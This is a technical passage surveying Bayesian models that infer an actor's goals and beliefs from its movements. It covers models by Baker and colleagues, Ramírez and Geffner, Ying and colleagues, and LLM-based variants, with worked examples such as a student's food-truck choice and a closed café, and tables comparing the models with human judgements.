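This is the simplest form of Baker and colleagues' 2009 model, with one fixed goal. The observer's position no longer matters because the view is the same from everywhere.

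The formula can use routes that the actor ignored as evidence about its goal. In one experimental maze, a figure walked around a wall towards two possible goals, and people rated the goals about equally likely until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to one goal, people rated that goal much less likely while the figure was still walking around the wall, as the model predicted.

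The actor's beliefs don't appear in the formula because the model assumes that the actor can see the whole maze, so its beliefs are always true. Baker and colleagues called this a limiting case of a more general scheme in which beliefs depend on what the actor can see. They left the general case for later because planning under uncertainty takes far more computation.

### Two more hidden variables

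Let $w$ stand for the facts about the world that the actor might be wrong about, such as whether the café is open, and let $\mu$ stand for the actor's own belief about those facts. The observer's joint belief then covers four things, $j_t(s, w, \mu, g)$. If the facts don't change, the prediction step becomes

$$\bar{j}_t(s, w, \mu, g) = \sum_{s', \mu'} P(\mu \mid \mu', s, w)\; P(s \mid s', w, \mu', g)\; j_{t-1}(s', w, \mu', g)$$

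The actor chooses its action based on its old belief $\mu'$ and its goal. The world determines which state that action leads to, which gives the second factor. The actor then revises its belief based on what it sees from that state, which gives the first factor. The correction step stays the same, except that a reading may now also depend on $w$.

Suppose the actor in the open 10-by-10 grid may think the café is open, think it is closed, or be unsure. The table then grows from 1,200 entries to 3,600 if the observer knows whether the café is open, and to 7,200 if it doesn't.

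If the actor always knows the facts, $\mu$ equals $w$ and the observer needs no separate variable for beliefs. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, studied this case with a puzzle in which a player collects keys from closed boxes to reach one of four gems. The player knows what is in the boxes, but the observer doesn't. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, box 1 probably has no blue key in it. Their program weights every combination of goal and box contents by how probable it makes the player's moves. This gives the ordinary joint belief, with the boxes included in the state. The program's results correlated with the ratings of 100 people at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about the player's beliefs.

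### An actor that can be wrong

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presented an early model that infers beliefs and desires together. Theory of mind is the human ability to reason about what others think and want. The fullest test came in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017).

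In their main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the other parking space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People watching this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. He wouldn't have walked past the Korean truck unless he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he found the Lebanese truck instead.

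The model gives each possible student a set of preferences and a starting belief about the hidden space. It computes how such a student would plan, assuming that each step carries a small penalty and that he sees everything in his line of sight, and then applies Bayes' rule. The first experiment compared the model's inferences with those of 16 people in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people inferred the locations of three food carts from the movements of someone who could see them. The table gives the correlations between the model's inferences and people's average judgements.

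| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Assuming that the actor knows the truth also made the inferences about his desires worse, because either a false belief or an unusual desire can explain the same walk. The simple rule based on direction matched people's judgements about beliefs as well as the full model did, but it needed separately fitted weights for each experiment and did worse on everything else. The 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within each type, the model's predictions were not detectably related to people's ratings.

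These correlations show that the model reasons much as people do, but they don't measure how often either is right about a real actor, which an observer needs to know.

### Searching drawers under uncertainty

In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner (2011) extended their planning approach to an actor that doesn't know everything about its world, watched by an observer that sees only some of its actions. In their example, the actor wants item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each item is in one of three drawers:

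| | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Item B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The actor knows these probabilities. When it looks in the right drawer, it overlooks the item one time in five. The observer sees the actor open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The actor must have closed drawer 1 before opening it again, so the observer missed at least one action.

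The actor's belief about where A is can explain why it goes back to drawer 1. If it wants A and fails to see it in drawer 1, its probability that A is there falls from 0.6 to 0.23, so drawer 2 becomes the better place to look. If it fails there too, its probability for drawer 1 goes back up to 0.6. An actor looking for B would be more likely to start with drawer 2 and then try drawer 3. The method gives a probability of 0.53 that the actor wants A, 0.31 that it wants B and 0.16 that it wants both.

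It finds these numbers by simulation:

1. For each goal, a planner estimates the expected cost of reaching the goal from different beliefs that the actor might have.
2. The program simulates the actor many times. At each step it draws an action using the Boltzmann rule, draws what the actor sees, and updates the actor's belief, until the actor reaches its goal.
3. It counts the runs that contain the observed actions in the right order, with any number of other actions between them. This fraction is the likelihood of the observations under that goal.
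4. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the priors.

The printed Boltzmann formula makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's expected cost. The exponent needs a minus sign. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions that cost 3 and 5, the formula gives the higher-cost action a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.12. The text describes an actor that prefers lower-cost actions, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

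The number of simulations matters because the observed sequence may be rare. If one run in 1,000 contains the sequence, 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time and give that goal a probability of zero. Ramírez and Geffner got good results with 1,000 runs or more per goal and used 10,000 for their main results.

Each cell in the next table gives accuracy, followed by how often the true goal was among those rated most likely. In the office domain, the actor wants to print an article, get coffee or do both, and doesn't know whether the printer is working. In the kitchen domain, it cooks one of five dishes and has to find the ingredients.

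| Domain | 30% of actions seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Kitchen | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Drawers | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.96 / 0.93 |

The second number is more useful because accuracy also counts every rejection of a wrong goal as a correct answer, so picking one of five dishes at random would score 0.68. The tests were small, with ten problems per goal at each level, and the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 in the drawers domain amounts to a single problem. The actors also used the same planner as the recogniser, which made them easier to recognise than people would be.

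The counting rule ignores how many actions the observer must have missed. Suppose every run for one goal consists of exactly the three observed actions, while every run for another has 12 actions and contains those three once. The rule gives both goals a likelihood of 1. But if the observer sees each action with probability 0.5, seeing exactly those three is 512 times as likely under the first goal. For cases where the observer may mistake one action for another, Ramírez and Geffner suggest giving each run a probability instead of a yes or no. The same change would solve this problem. They also suggest marking some actions as impossible to miss, so that not seeing one is evidence that the actor didn't do it.

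The actor in this method can be ignorant, but the observer always knows what the actor believed at the start. To relax this assumption, Ramírez and Geffner propose listing the possible starting beliefs, giving each a prior probability, and inferring the goal and starting belief as a pair. With three goals and two starting beliefs, the program would simulate six kinds of actor. They did not test this proposal, and they left cases where the actor and the observer have different models of the world as an open challenge.

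### Counting possible beliefs

A starting belief is a set of probabilities, so there are infinitely many. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, make the list finite by dividing each belief into $k$ equal particles and placing them on the $n$ possible states of the world. The number of different beliefs is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}$$

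Three particles over four states can represent 20 different beliefs. In 4 of them the actor is certain of one state, in 12 it gives one state a probability of 2/3 and another 1/3, and in 4 it considers three states equally likely. Representing a belief that all four states are equally likely would take at least four particles.

The puzzle again has gems, doors and boxes, but the player no longer knows where the keys are. The program lists every combination of goal, true state and starting belief. The smallest puzzles had 4 goals, 3 states and 10 beliefs, or 120 combinations, and the largest had 4 × 9 × 165 = 5,940. For each combination, the program tracks what the player would see and believe, then applies Bayes' rule to the player's actions. This took about 0.1 seconds per action in the smallest puzzles and 20 seconds in the largest. With 100 possible states, three particles would allow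 171,700 beliefs for each goal and state.

To save time, the program estimates the cost of an action by averaging over the states that the player considers possible:

$$\hat{Q}_g(\mu, a) = \sum_{w} \mu(w)\; Q_g(w, a)$$

Here $Q_g(w, a)$ is the cost of action $a$ to a player who knows the state is $w$. The average can explain why a player opens a box that may contain a key, but not why a player makes a detour only to gather information, because someone who knew the state would never make one. By contrast, Baker and colleagues noted in 2017 that their model, which plans under uncertainty, would sometimes have the student go to a nearby window to look for the truck before walking around the building.

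The "language-augmented" part of the model evaluates English sentences about the player's beliefs. A language model translates each sentence into a formula, which is then checked against the beliefs the model has inferred. For a sentence that says the player "believes" something, the player must give it a probability of at least 0.75, while "might" requires only 0.20. Ying and colleagues fitted these thresholds to people's ratings.

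| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 |
| Player heads straight for its goal without planning | 0.40 |
| Player knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, best of several prompts | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best of several prompts | 0.23 |

The full model reached 0.81 with hand-checked translations, so translation errors account for only part of the remaining difference. The version in which the player knows where the keys are does badly because it can't explain why a player would open an empty box. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

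### Language models as the actor model

Enumerating beliefs and planning from each one becomes impractical in a furnished apartment. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Bayes' rule but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. For example, someone who wants wine and believes it is in a cabinet is unlikely to walk past the cabinet without opening it.

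Large models know more about households, but training them for this task is expensive. The researchers therefore train a small model and use the change in its predictions to correct a large one:

$$\bar{\pi}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a)\; \frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}$$

Suppose the large model rates two actions equally likely, and training moved the small model's probability for the first from 0.3 to 0.6. The corrected large model then gives the first action a probability of 0.78.

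They tested this on 600 questions about videos of simulated people searching for household objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Questions about beliefs | Questions about goals |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, corrected by a small model | 87.1 | 76.9 |
| Best earlier method | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 84.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, uncorrected | 82.0 | 60.0 |

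When beliefs and goals are weighted equally, the corrected model scores 82.0%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method and 93.0% for people. The corrected model's published total is 81.3%, which instead gives equal weight to seven types of question. The correction mattered most for goals. On one type of goal question, it raised the 405B model's accuracy from 21% to about 76%. The small model learned from apartment scenes, but the method scored about 80% in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space.

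The method chooses between explanations supplied in a question. Without such a question, an observer would have to propose the possible beliefs itself. It would also need reliable action probabilities, because Bayes' rule multiplies them over many steps and a small bias in each can lead to high confidence in the wrong explanation.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot and a person who see the same construction from different sides. The method first prompts a language model to predict what the person would do under each possible target, given the person's view. It then prompts the model to score how well each prediction fits what the person did. This avoids planning separately for every target, but the scores measure compatibility and are not calibrated probabilities.

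### A mistake or a different goal

An actor's actions depend on both its goal and its beliefs, so some pairs of goal and belief predict the same behaviour. The observer can tell which pair is right only when the actor reaches a situation where the predictions differ, which is often when the actor discovers that it was mistaken.

Suppose a person wants either coffee or a library book, with equal probability. The library is to the east, past a café that is closed today. A kiosk to the west also sells coffee. The observer knows the café is closed and thinks a person who wants coffee has a 0.8 chance of not knowing. At each step, the person has a 0.9 chance of moving in the direction that suits their goal and belief. They take three steps east to a corner, where they can see the café's "closed" sign, and then turn back west.

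| Explanation | At the start | After three steps east | After turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, thinks the café is open | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Wants coffee, knows it is closed | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wants the library | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the person thinks the café is open until they see the sign. The three steps east hardly help the observer choose between this explanation and the library explanation, and 300 steps along the same street wouldn't either. The turn at the corner distinguishes them fairly well.

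By contrast, an observer that assumes the person knew about the café gives the library a probability of 0.999 after three steps. The turn lowers this only to 0.988, because the observer has already treated the walk east as overwhelming evidence against coffee.

A change of mind could also explain the turn. Baker and colleagues opened their 2009 paper with a woman who stops in the street and runs back the other way, and asked whether she was acting erratically, had changed her mind or had just finished an errand. A fourth explanation is that she realized she had made a mistake. Where she turns helps to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind, because people can change their minds anywhere but tend to correct a mistake where new information comes into view.

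The observer can't always detect a mistake. If the person gives up and goes home before reaching the corner, the observer can't tell whether they wanted coffee or a book. It then has to rely on its priors, including how likely it thought the person was to know about the café.

### What a moving observer adds

None of these studies lets the observer choose its viewpoint while inferring the actor's beliefs. In principle, the planning methods for the ordinary joint belief still apply, using the longer prediction step, and the actor's beliefs change which views are valuable.

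In the café example, suppose the observer can watch either the corner or the street before it. Seeing the actor take one more step along the street leaves the expected sum of squared goal probabilities at about 0.51, while seeing what the actor does at the corner raises it to 0.82. The corner is the better place to watch because the actor will learn something there, even though the observer already knows what the sign says.

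A moving observer can also look at things that the actor can't see, such as the far side of the food-truck building. It has to record what it finds under $w$ and leave $\mu$ unchanged, since the actor hasn't seen it. To know when $\mu$ should change, the observer needs to know where the actor was and which way it was facing. If the observer lost sight of the actor near the corner, it has to allow that the actor may or may not have seen the sign.

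The observer can learn about the goal by looking at the world after the actor has gone. Suppose the observer hasn't checked the café and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is closed, then sees the person turn back at the corner. The turn raises that chance to 0.66 and the probability that the person wants coffee from 0.44 to 0.73. If the observer then finds the café closed, the probability of coffee rises to 0.88. If the café is open, the probability falls back to 0.44, because nothing at the corner would have made a coffee drinker turn back. An observer with the ordinary joint belief would learn nothing from looking at a place where the actor couldn't be.

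Under the keyhole assumption, the actor ignores the observer, so it needs beliefs only about the world. If it also tries to work out what the observer knows, its beliefs have to include a model of the observer's inferences. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example with two people, Zoe and Ali. Zoe meets Ali at a bar, infers from this where he works, and uses that inference to guess which bar he will choose the next day. A single network of probabilities can't represent her choice, because one step in making it is an inference about Ali. A robot would need the same kind of nested model to interpret a person who knows it is watching and walks towards the library to mislead it.
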